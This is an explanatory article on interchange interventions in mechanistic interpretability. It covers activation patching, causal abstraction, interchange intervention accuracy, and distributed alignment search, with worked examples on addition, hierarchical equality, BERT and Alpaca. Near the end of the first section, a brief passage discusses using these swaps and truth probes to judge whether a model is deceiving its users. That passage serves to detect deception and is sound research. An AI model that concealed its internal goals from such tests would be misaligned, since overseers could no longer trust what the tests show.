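# Interchange Interventions as Evidence of a Model's Causal Variables

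## Causal variables inside a neural network

In an interchange intervention, a researcher copies part of a neural network's internal state from its run on one input into its run on another, then checks whether the output changes as a proposed explanation predicts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, use this experiment to test claims that some part of a network represents a particular quantity and that the network's output depends on it.

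Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read all its numbers and trace every calculation. In that sense, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, people already know all the low-level causes of the network's behavior. They lack a description that is short enough for a person to reason with and that holds for untested inputs. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the example of a language model that refuses a request. The cause might be an internal quantity that tracks toxicity, or something that merely tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. Both explanations might fit every recorded refusal but predict different responses to a polite question about the history of an ethnic minority.

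### Activations, the residual stream and subspaces

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights (numbers set during training that stay the same for every input), and passes on a new list. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one internal point while processing one input, so activations change from input to input.

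Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate list of numbers for each token's position. For example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The list at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list rather than replacing it, so the residual stream after any layer equals the token's starting list plus everything the layers have added up to that point (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

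Suppose the list held only four numbers. A token starts as (2, 0, 1, 0). The first layer adds (0, 5, 0, 0) and the second adds (0, 0, −1, 3), which gives an activation of (2, 5, 0, 3). Neither layer changed the initial 2, so any later layer can still use it, but the second layer erased the 1 by adding −1. Real lists range from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but one layer can add information to it that a much later layer uses.

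Attention, one component of each layer, moves information to a position from the residual streams of earlier positions, but not later ones. The other component, the multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at a position into a score for every possible next token.

Since so much information shares one list, researchers often use subspaces to change part of an activation and leave the rest alone. If one input produces the activation (2, 5, 0, 3) and another produces (7, 1, 4, 3) at the same point, swapping the subspace made up of the first two numbers changes the first activation to (7, 1, 0, 3). A subspace can also be a slanted direction, such as the one along which the first two numbers rise by equal amounts. An activation's position along that direction depends on the sum of those two numbers, which is 7 for the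 first input and 8 for the second. Swapping along it changes the first activation to (2.5, 5.5, 0, 3). The first two numbers now add up to 8, but the difference between them is unchanged, and so are the other two numbers.

Slanted directions matter because a transformer need not store a quantity in a single coordinate. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the entire residual stream and adjust the weights that interact with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A single activation often responds to several unrelated concepts. Finding the right directions is a separate problem, which some methods address by learning them automatically.

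### What it means to compute an intermediate quantity

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, start from a network that takes in three numbers and outputs their sum. A person might do this by adding the first two numbers and then adding the third. As a hypothesis about the network, the procedure becomes a short program:

```
S1 = x + y
w  = z
output = S1 + w
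```

This program is a causal model, which consists of named variables, the values each may take, and a rule that determines each variable's value from the others. S1 and w are the program's intermediate causal variables. Intervening on a causal model means replacing one variable's rule with a constant. In an example from a Stanford AI Lab blog post, the input (1, 3, 5) gives S1 a value of 4 and produces an output of 9. Setting S1 to 9 and leaving everything else alone changes the output to 14.

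The network's ordinary answers cannot show whether the program describes it, because a network that added y and z first, or summed all three numbers in a single step, would give the same totals. Saying that the network *computes* x + y along the way means that some part of it plays the causal role of S1. If that part is put into the state it has when x + y is 9, the rest of the network should output 9 + z, whatever x and y are in the current input.

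This is a fairly modest claim. The activation at that place may contain other things besides x + y, and may even vary with z. The causal model implies only that this extra content doesn't affect the output.

### Why reading a quantity does not show that the network uses it

An easier way to look for x + y is to check whether the activations contain it, usually with a probe, a classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activation by learned weights, adds a constant and turns the result into a prediction. If a probe does well on new examples, the activations carry information about the property, but the network may not use it.

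The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues contains a network small enough to check by hand, with three internal units that hold x + y, x + y + z, and z. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold (3, 6, 3) and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers x + y perfectly, even though nothing downstream depends on that unit.

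When the same network runs on (4, 5, 6), its first unit holds 9. The intervention replaces the first unit's 3 in the original run with this 9, so the activation becomes (9, 6, 3). If the first unit had the causal role of S1, the output would now be 9 + 3 = 12, but it is still 6.

Trained networks also contain information that they don't use. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model to count squares and rectangles, then compared probes with activation swaps across the model's 12 layers. In the final layers, probes on the image patches that contained objects recovered the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying those patches' activations between images with different counts did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but copying the activation of one object from a two-object image into a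 one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that a location is irrelevant. Huang and Chang studied only one small model on an artificial task, and checked the pattern of swaps on only 20 pairs of images. Their results are still consistent with *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which found that a probe's success on a property in the language model BERT did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

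The gap may have a mundane explanation. An early layer may have used the information for a step that is now finished, and no later layer has removed it. Or the probe may be detecting something that correlates with the property. Barez and colleagues mention word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe that appears to detect nouns and verbs could instead be responding to how common the words are.

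A probe establishes a correlation, but the claim at issue is about causes. Other sciences test such claims by changing the suspected cause and watching the effect. Interpretability researchers can do this easily, since they can set any number inside a network to any value and run it again. Elazar and colleagues deleted a property from the activations to see whether performance suffered. But if performance holds up after a deletion, the network may have had a second copy of the information elsewhere. If performance drops, the researcher learns that the deleted material mattered, but not much about its role. Researchers can make a sharper prediction by copying in a value from another run, because they must use their explanation to specify the new output beforehand.

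### The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum

A pair of prompts from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, shows how this works in a language model. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model continues with "Paris". Given "The Colosseum is in", it continues with "Rome". To find out where the model carries the information that makes the difference, a researcher runs it three times:

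1. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, saving the activations. This input is the *source*.
2. On the Colosseum prompt, noting the answer. This input is the *base*.
3. On the base again, but with the activation at one chosen layer and position overwritten by the saved activation from the source. The remaining layers then compute as usual from the altered state.

If the third run ends in "Paris", the transplanted activation carried enough information to change the answer. Lincroft and colleagues showed this in a working model by copying the layer-20 activation at the token "Tower" into the same layer of the run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The model makes that prediction at the end of the prompt, several tokens after the landmark's name, so attention in later layers must have carried the copied information there.

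The differences between the two prompts determine what a swap can detect. These two share a language, a sentence structure and a request for a location, so a component that handles any of those would look the same in both runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes other source prompts for the same base prompt. An Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would help locate where the model represents the prompt's language. Pairing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would identify what determines which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

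Even with well-chosen prompts, the output "Paris" is consistent with more than one causal model. The activation at "Tower" might represent the landmark, with later layers looking up its city, or the lookup might already have happened, so that the activation represents the city. When Lincroft and colleagues converted that activation straight into words by applying the model's final step to it early, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, which suggests that the activation held more than the name of a city. A base prompt that asks when the Colosseum was completed could separate the two explanations, because copying in a different landmark should change the date, while copying in only a different city should not.

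The technique has several names. Papers on language models often call it activation patching, while "interchange intervention" comes from work in which researchers write down a causal model first. Heimersheim and Nanda also list causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis, and Zhang and Nanda add representation denoising. "Causal tracing" sometimes refers to a variant that adds random noise to the base prompt, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term because this causes confusion. Causal mediation analysis is a broader framework for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. "Swap" and "transplant" are informal words for the same operation as an interchange intervention.

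Once a researcher has written down a causal model, the swap becomes a test that the explanation can fail. The researcher makes matching changes in the causal model and in the network for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the causal model predicts. An explanation can also pass because the chosen inputs don't distinguish it from other explanations, as the addition network shows. Geiger and colleagues illustrate their 2021 method with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. If the chosen place holds x + y, the swapped run should output 9 + 3 = 12. But a place that held y + z would give 11 + 1, and one that held x + z would give 10 + 2, so all three hypotheses predict 12. With (1, 3, 5) as the base, they predict 14, 12 and 13 respectively.

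Choosing better inputs removes that ambiguity. Others are harder to remove because the swap itself disturbs the network and may produce the predicted output through a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary runs. So even when the swapped run behaves as the explanation predicts, it is unclear how much we can infer about what the network does without the swap.

Saying that a model is deceiving its users or pursuing a goal means that something inside it steers its behaviour. A probe alone cannot establish this. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that removing internal features that mattered only to a truth probe flipped 6 per cent of a model's answers, while removing features to which the model's output was also sensitive flipped up to 27 per cent. An interchange intervention tests for the causal role directly, but it can succeed even when the explanation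 is wrong, so anyone who uses one to judge whether a model is deceptive or safe needs to know how easily that can happen.

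## The swap test and what it predicts

Geiger and colleagues illustrate interchange interventions in *Causal Abstraction* with the hierarchical equality task, which is small enough to work through by hand. The input is a row of four items, and the correct answer is "true" if the items match in both the left and right pairs or in neither, or in symbols, (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). AABB and ABCD are both "true", while AABC is "false" because only its left pair matches.

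The obvious causal model has two intermediate variables, the left equality L and the right equality R:

```
L = (x1 = x2)
R = (x3 = x4)
output = (L = R)
```

Suppose a researcher suspects that one part of a network, which we can call the site, holds the value of L. With AABC as the base and DEFF as the source, the test goes like this:

1. Run the causal model on DEFF. D and E differ, so L is false.
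2. Run the causal model on AABC, but hold L at "false". R still comes from the base, where B and C differ, so R is false too. L and R now agree, and the model predicts "true".
3. Copy the site's activation from the network's run on DEFF into its run on AABC, and check whether the answer is "true".

Without the swap, the answer to both inputs is "false", so the network can't pass by repeating its answer to either the base or the source. It has to combine the left pair of one input with the right pair of the other.

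Geiger and colleagues credit the swap to a 2020 paper by Geiger and others. In 2021 they made it the last step of a general method, in which researchers write down a causal model, search the network for places that might correspond to its variables, and test each place with swaps. They applied the method to two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct labels came from an algorithm that compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results, so the researchers used that algorithm as the causal model. A network based on the language model BERT got 88 per cent of new examples right, and swaps showed that it partly shared the algorithm's structure. Swaps showed no such structure in a simpler network, which got 46 per cent right. The general theory, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025,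 treats activation patching, causal mediation analysis and several other methods as special cases.

### From single swaps to causal abstraction

Let C be the causal model, N the network, V the variable under test and P the site. Write C with the subscript V ← s for the causal model with V held at the value it takes on the source s, and N with the subscript P ← s for the network with the matching swap. The explanation passes on a base b if both give the same answer. When this happens for every possible base and source, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, as far as V is concerned:

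$$C_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{P \leftarrow s}(b) \quad \text{for every } b \text{ and } s$$

A network usually outputs scores rather than a single answer, so the researcher takes the highest-scoring answer before comparing. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the equation only requires the network to get that input right. Causal abstraction is therefore a stricter requirement than ordinary accuracy. A causal model with several variables also requires swaps with more than one source, such as taking L from one input and R from another.

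The comparison depends on an alignment map, which specifies which part of the activations stands for L and which values there count as "true" or "false". Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to show how this works. Its inputs are shapes instead of letters, and four units in its first layer depend on the difference between the numerical codes for the first two shapes. All four units are zero if the shapes match; otherwise, their values depend on which shapes they are. Three possible shapes give six ordered pairs of different shapes, so the map sends one pattern of activation to "true" and six to "false". The four units contain more detail than L does, but the extra detail never changes the final answer.

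Three shapes in four positions make 81 inputs, so swapping one equality gives 6,561 pairings of base and source. Swapping both equalities from separate sources gives 531,441 combinations. The paper's code confirms that the hand-built network matches the causal model on all of them.

Trained networks rarely match this well, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. If D is the set of base and source pairs, then

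$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{P \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows how IIA differs from ordinary accuracy. The network in the example has two internal units and should output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. A true first input adds 0.45 to the first unit and 0.05 to the second. A true second input adds 0.05 to the first unit and 0.5 to the second. The network outputs "true" if the units add up to more than 1. The total is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right.

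Under the proposed causal model, each unit stands for one input. With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, swapping the first unit gives the causal model "true" from the source and "true" from the base, so it predicts "true". But the network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95, and outputs "false". On ordinary inputs, it had relied on the small contribution that each input makes to the other's unit. Across both units and all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, 6 of the 32 swaps fail, for an IIA of 81.25 per cent. The researchers then trained the network on a failed swap, which changed its weights slightly and raised the IIA to 100 per cent without changing its answers to ordinary inputs.

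### Exact, approximate and restricted versions

Strict causal abstraction requires the two results to match on every intervention, so the network with an IIA of 81.25 per cent doesn't qualify. Geiger and colleagues' approximate version leaves three choices open: how to measure the similarity between the two results, how often to sample each intervention, and how to summarise the similarities. IIA scores each result as a match or a mismatch and takes the average. Another definition in the literature takes the worst case. A network that fails one swap in 10,000 has an IIA of 99.99 per cent, but on a worst-case measure it scores no better than one that fails thousands. An average can also hide the fact that all the failures occur on one kind of input. Which measure is more appropriate depends on the use. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety might require a perfectly faithful explanation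 for some kinds of input and a looser one elsewhere.

Another difference is which interventions the researcher has to consider. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) distinguishes constructive abstraction, which covers every intervention on the relevant parts of the detailed system, from the weaker interchange abstraction, which covers only the values that some input produces. In one example, 99 people vote on a petition. The detailed causal model has a variable for each vote, while the simpler one has only the number of "yes" votes in each of three groups of 33. There are more than 500 million ways for exactly 20 people in a group to vote "yes". Constructive abstraction requires all of them to have the same effect on the result, including any that could never occur, while interchange abstraction requires this only of the patterns that the model's background conditions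 can produce.

In a neural network, this restriction excludes most possible interventions. The first unit in the two-input network takes only the values 0, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5. A researcher could set it to 30, which would make the network output "true" whatever the second unit's value, but 30 doesn't correspond to any value of the causal variable. Geiger and colleagues leave the alignment map undefined for such activations, so the result wouldn't count for or against the explanation.

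The restriction applies to each swapped part, not to the network's whole state. In the failed swap above, the first unit held 0.45 and the second held 0.5. Both values occur on ordinary inputs, but never together. Interchange interventions can therefore put a network into states that no input produces, even though every value they copy comes from a real run.

### Choosing pairs that separate explanations

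Suppose the network answers "true" when the researcher copies the site's activation from DEFF into the run on AABC. The left-equality explanation predicts this, but so does the rival explanation that the site holds a copy of x1. If the site held x1, the swap would make the rest of the network behave as though the input were DABC. Neither pair matches in DABC, so the answer would also be "true".

Unlike the first swap, a swap with DDFF as the source can distinguish the two explanations. The left pairs of DDFF and AABC both match, so if the swapped activations encode L, L stays true and the answer should stay "false". If they hold a copy of x1 instead, the swap again turns the input into DABC, and the answer should be "true".

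A correct prediction that nothing changes is weak evidence on its own, because nothing would change at a site that the network doesn't use either. The swap from DEFF rules that out. Adding DDFG as a source gives every explanation in this table a different set of predictions, with AABC as the base throughout:

| What the site holds | Source DEFF | Source DDFF | Source DDFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left equality | true | false | false |
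| Copy of x1 | true | true | true |
| Right equality | true | true | false |
| Final answer | false | true | false |
| Nothing the network uses | false | false | false |

No two sources could have done this, because each swap has two possible outcomes, so two swaps can distinguish at most four explanations. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, that telling C explanations apart takes at least log₂ C tests in the worst case when each test has two possible outcomes.

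Testing many random pairs doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the researcher draws every letter at random from an alphabet of 26. Two letters match once in 26 draws on average, so L is nearly always false. If the site holds x1, the swapped network compares the source's first letter with the base's second, while the causal model uses the result of comparing the source's first and second letters. Both comparisons come out "different" so often that they agree on (25/26)² + (1/26)² = 92.6 per cent of swaps. A site that the network doesn't use would also have an IIA of 92.6 per cent. If the researcher instead makes half of the left pairs match, both scores fall to 50 per cent.

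So the same wrong explanation, tested at the same site in the same network, can score 92.6 per cent or 50 per cent depending on how the researcher samples the inputs. If every source were like DEFF, whose left pair differs and whose first letter doesn't appear in the base, the copy of x1 would score 100 per cent. An IIA means little unless it is reported with the pairs used and the rival explanations they could have exposed.

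Khanzadeh and colleagues give a procedure for choosing interventions. It starts with all the candidate causal models that fit the ordinary data. At each step, the researcher runs an intervention on which some of the remaining candidates disagree and discards those that predicted the wrong result. The procedure stops when no intervention within a fixed distance of the original input can separate the remaining candidates.

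The researchers tried this on networks that read images of three coloured digits, in which each digit's colour tracked its size. After training on 60,000 images, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers changed one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26 per cent of the time. Testing on more images in which colour and size went together could not have revealed this. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was responding to. It edits images rather than swapping activations, but a researcher could choose base and source pairs in the same way.

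Some explanations make identical predictions for every base-source pair. Suppose the site holds copies of both x1 and x2, and a later layer compares them. Swapping the site would bring in the source's x1 and x2, and the later layer would compute whether they match, so the result would always be the same as swapping L. To separate these explanations, the researcher has to change the intervention as well as the inputs, for instance by swapping smaller parts of the site. If one part holds only x1, swapping that part should produce the results predicted in the table's second row.

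### What a failed swap shows

A failed swap is evidence that at least one of three claims is wrong: that the network uses the variable, that this site holds it, or that changing this site alone is enough to change the variable's value. It doesn't show which one.

The network may not use the variable. It might answer correctly by some other method, or it might get the task wrong on those inputs, so researchers also need its accuracy without any swap. The variable may also be in the network, but not where the researcher looked. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues treat each possible placement of the variables as a separate hypothesis, so when one site fails, they test the next. Even a search through every unit can miss a variable that lies along a direction that combines several units, though a method that learns such directions has found the two equalities in networks trained on this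 task.

A network might also hold L in two places. If later layers average the two copies, changing one from "true" to "false" may not move the average far enough to change the answer. In that case, swapping either copy alone would fail, but swapping both would succeed. A site can also be too large. If it contains both L and R, copying it from DEFF into AABC brings in "false" for L and "true" for R, so the network answers "false" instead of the predicted "true".

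The pattern across several swaps can help locate the error. Swapping a site that contains both equalities gives the same results as swapping one that holds the final answer. A researcher who sees those results, shown in the table's fourth row, could try a smaller part of the site. If two sites each held a copy of L, swapping either one alone would produce the last row, making it look inactive, while swapping both together would produce the first row. A single average score would hide these differences.

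### What a perfect score establishes

An IIA of 100 per cent means that swapping at the site had the predicted effect on every pair the researcher tested. This rules out any explanation that predicted a different result for any of those pairs. When the test covers every possible pair, as it does for the hand-built network, the result proves that the causal model and the network give the same answers under all such swaps.

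Testing every pair of base and source inputs is rarely possible. The addition network from the 2021 paper takes three numbers between 0 and 9, so it has only 1,000 possible inputs, but these make a million pairs. Language models accept far more inputs, so researchers test a sample.

Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen swaps all succeed. If the true failure rate were 0.3 per cent, this would happen about 5 per cent of the time, so a much higher rate is unlikely. For the addition network, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 failing pairs out of a million. The estimate applies only to pairs that come from the same source as the sample. A thousand successes on short English prompts don't bound the failure rate for long prompts or prompts in other languages.

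A perfect score also doesn't show that the explanation is the only one that fits. Copies of x1 and x2 would pass every test of the left equality, and there are proofs that a sufficiently flexible alignment map can make many different explanations fit. Similarly, Khanzadeh and colleagues' guarantee that the remaining candidates agree with the real system holds only if the true causal model was on the original list. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could finish normally and still give a false guarantee about interventions on that unit. Twenty further interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69 per cent of these false guarantees. A researcher who has already found an explanation that passes can therefore still learn something from swaps that weren't chosen to test a known rival.

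### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, also copies activations between runs, but it makes swaps that the explanation implies should not matter. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the procedure replaces the activations at every connection in the network with those from a random input. If the explanation gives the connection a role, that input must give the relevant causal variable the same value as the base input does. The score is the share of the network's original performance that remains after the swaps.

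With AABC as the base, the procedure could replace the activation at the supposed site of L with one from DDFG, since the left pair matches in both. The answer should stay "false". If the site held x1 instead, the answer would change to "true" and performance would drop. If the network doesn't use the site, this replacement would not change the answer, but the procedure also randomises the connections that the explanation leaves out. If those connections carry the information about the left pair, performance drops.

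Causal scrubbing uses the causal model to choose inputs and never changes a variable in it, so it tests whether the network keeps its original answer when the explanation implies that it should. An interchange intervention can also set L to a value that the base doesn't have, which tests whether the network then outputs "true" for AABC.

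## Learning where a variable is stored

Each test so far began with a site where the researcher already suspected the variable was stored. Finding such a site is a separate problem, because even a small network has too many candidates to test them all. A layer of 32 neurons, the units that each compute one number in the layer's activation, contains about 600 million different groups of 16. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimated that testing every such group on the hierarchical equality task would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years, compared with the little over eight minutes that their own method took.

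That method is distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher still chooses the causal model, the layer and the token position, but DAS learns which part of the activation to swap. It uses gradient descent, the procedure that also trains a network's weights. Gradient descent repeatedly measures the error, calculates how a small change to each adjustable number would affect it, and makes the changes that reduce it.

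### Why single neurons are often the wrong unit

A network can spread one variable over several neurons and use the same neurons for another variable. Any group of neurons that holds all of the first variable then also holds some of the second, so swapping the group's activations changes both.

Researchers disagree about how much individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description of the model as sparse autoencoders, which are separate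 networks trained to break activations into simpler features.

But a neuron with one clear job may still be only a small part of a variable. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. All these results concern neurons in the multilayer perceptrons, but in language models researchers mostly apply DAS to the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special status.

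### Rotate, swap, rotate back

DAS describes the activation in terms of new directions, which it learns. It does so by multiplying the activation by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the activation without stretching it or losing any information. Multiplying by the transpose of R undoes the rotation. After choosing a number of dimensions k and a starting value for R, the researcher repeats these steps over many pairs of inputs:

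1. Run the causal model on the base with the variable held at its value from the source. This gives the predicted answer.
2. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each activation at the chosen layer and position by R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
4. Multiply the result by the transpose of R, which returns it to the network's own coordinates, and run the remaining layers.
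5. Compare the network's answer with the predicted one, and adjust R so that the predicted answer becomes more probable. The network's weights never change.

If h with the subscripts b and s stands for the two activations, and M is a matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new activation is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big(M R h_s + (I-M) R h_b\big)$$

The same formula can be written with A, the first k rows of R:

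$$h' = h_b + A^{\top}A\,(h_s - h_b)$$

This version takes the difference between the two activations, keeps only the part that lies in the learned subspace, and adds that part to the base activation. With several causal variables, each has its own block of rotated coordinates, and each block can come from a different source.

The loss, the error that gradient descent reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R\big(C_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

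where the probability is the one that the network assigns to the causal model's predicted answer after the swap. The IIA can't serve as the loss directly, because a tiny change to R usually leaves it the same, which gives the search no direction in which to move.

Laird (2024) explains in *Distributed Alignment Search* that DAS assumes each causal variable occupies a linear subspace and that the subspaces of different variables are orthogonal. DAS could therefore miss a variable stored along a curve. Nonlinear maps might find it, but they introduce other problems.

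### A swap in two dimensions

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that takes two inputs, each 1 for "true" or 0 for "false", and should answer "true" only if both are true. Its two neurons hold the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the neurons' activations add up to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) produce the activations (−0.34, 0.94), which add up to 0.60, so the network answers "false". The inputs (1, 1) produce (0.60, 1.28), which add up to 1.88, so it answers "true".

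The causal model has one variable for each input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, setting the first variable to its source value makes both variables true, so the causal model predicts "true". Swapping the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The first neuron depends on both inputs, so the swap brought in some of the source's second input, while the second neuron still carried part of the base's first input.

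Rotating both activations back by 20 degrees turns them into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28). These coordinates sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as predicted. The network was the same in both tests, so the failure in the first test came from the choice of coordinates.

Gradient descent could find this direction in small steps. If the swap runs along the first neuron's axis, the total is 1.54; at 10 degrees from it the total is 1.74, and at 20 degrees 1.88. But for this pair of inputs the total keeps rising until 32.5 degrees, which is too far. At that angle, copying from (1, 0) into (1, 1) changes the answer to "false", although the first input is true in both. Other pairs are needed to correct this, and even all 16 together don't fix the angle exactly, because every direction between about 14 and 23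 degrees gives the predicted answer on all of them.

### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the hierarchical equality task, using small three-layer networks that answered every new example correctly. They trained rotations for a causal model with both equalities as intermediate variables and, for comparison, one with only the identity of the first item. Half the correct answers were "true" and half were "false", so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

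In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the two equalities reached an IIA of 100 per cent when each had eight dimensions, and 88 per cent when each had one. The best groups of neurons found by a direct search scored 60 per cent. Replacing the learned rotation with the closest one that lined up with individual neurons gave an IIA of at most 73 per cent. The IIA for the identity of the first item was at most 52 per cent in that layer.

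The first-item test covered the whole layer, so the researchers also tested within the subspace for the left equality. They kept its rotation fixed and trained a second rotation inside it to find the first item's identity. This scored 50 or 51 per cent. The subspace seemed to encode whether the two items matched, but not which items they were.

Their other experiment used a version of BERT trained on the MoNLI dataset. Each example has two sentences that differ by one word, and one of the two words is more general. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". A "not" in both sentences reverses the relation. "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't entail "The people are not playing instruments", since they might be playing the piano. The causal model therefore has one variable for whether the first word entails the second, and another for whether the sentences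 contain a negation.

BERT adds a special token to every input and uses its final activation to classify the sentences. Geiger and colleagues searched the activations at that token, which have 768 dimensions. In layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, the IIA was 100 per cent. The direct search over neurons reached at most 60 per cent in any layer.

Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the entailment subspace and found that the subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with scores of 97 to 98 per cent. BERT was storing a pair of word identities, from which later layers could compute the entailment relation, rather than a single true-or-false variable. As in the equality example, only swapping smaller parts could reveal this, and a researcher who had stopped at the first rotation would have concluded that BERT stores the relation itself.

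These published scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs used to train the rotations, so they could reflect overfitting. The risk is lower for the equality task, where the rotation matrix had at most 32 by 32 entries and was trained on 640,000 pairs. MoNLI's matrix had 768 by 768 entries, or nearly 590,000, and was trained on 24,000 pairs, which makes overfitting much easier.

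### Boundless DAS and the price-tagging task

In DAS, the researcher chooses k. One option is to make it as small as possible. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) searched for a single direction at each layer and position, then measured the effects on 100 new pairs of sentences. But a small k will miss a variable that takes up more dimensions. Trying every k in a large model would require thousands of separate searches.

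Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, turned the size of the subspace into something the search can learn. Their method, Boundless DAS, gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it comes from the source. For a subspace that starts at the first coordinate and ends at a boundary B, the weight of coordinate i is roughly

$$m_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(B-i)/\beta}}$$

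With B = 3 and β = 1, the first coordinate has weight 0.88, the third 0.5 and the fifth 0.12. Because the weights change smoothly, gradient descent can adjust B and the rotation together. The researchers shrink β during training to sharpen the boundary, then round every weight to 0 or 1 before measuring the IIA.

They applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, Alpaca had to say yes if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. It got 85 per cent of these right. The rotation matrix had 16.8 million entries, and they trained it separately at many token positions in seven of the model's layers, with three runs each.

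They compared four causal models. One has a variable for whether the amount is above the lower price, and another adds a second variable for whether it is below the upper price. A third uses the midpoint between the prices, and the fourth passes on both prices as a single variable. The table gives the highest IIA across all positions and layers.

| Causal model | Test | Accuracy without swaps | Highest IIA |
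|---|---|---|---|
| Lower price | Original instructions | 85% | 90% |
| Both prices checked | Original instructions | 85% | 86% |
| Midpoint | Original instructions | 85% | 70% |
| Prices as one variable | Original instructions | 85% | 72% |
| Lower price | Different prices | 95% | 95% |
| Both prices checked | Unrelated text added | 84% | 83% |
| Both prices checked | "True" or "False" as the answer | 84% | 83% |

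The last two causal models did worse than their scores suggest, since a random rotation gave them about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the first two. The first two could both be correct, because a network that checks both prices also checks the lower one. An IIA can exceed the network's ordinary accuracy, as in the first row, because a swap sometimes puts the network in a state from which it answers better.

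The last three rows are the strongest evidence in the table. For the test with different prices, Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on instructions that all contained "between 5.49 dollars and 8.49 dollars", then applied it unchanged to instructions with "between 2.51 dollars and 5.51 dollars". A subspace that encoded particular prices should have failed this test. The "True" or "False" test makes it unlikely that the subspace merely pushed the model towards the word "yes" or "no". In the successful searches, each variable needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the 4,096 dimensions (roughly 200 to 400).

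### Locating sites by their effects

Boundless DAS still requires a separate search at each layer and position. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) speed this up in *PLOT* (progressive localization via optimal transport) by first looking for sites that have the right effect on the output.

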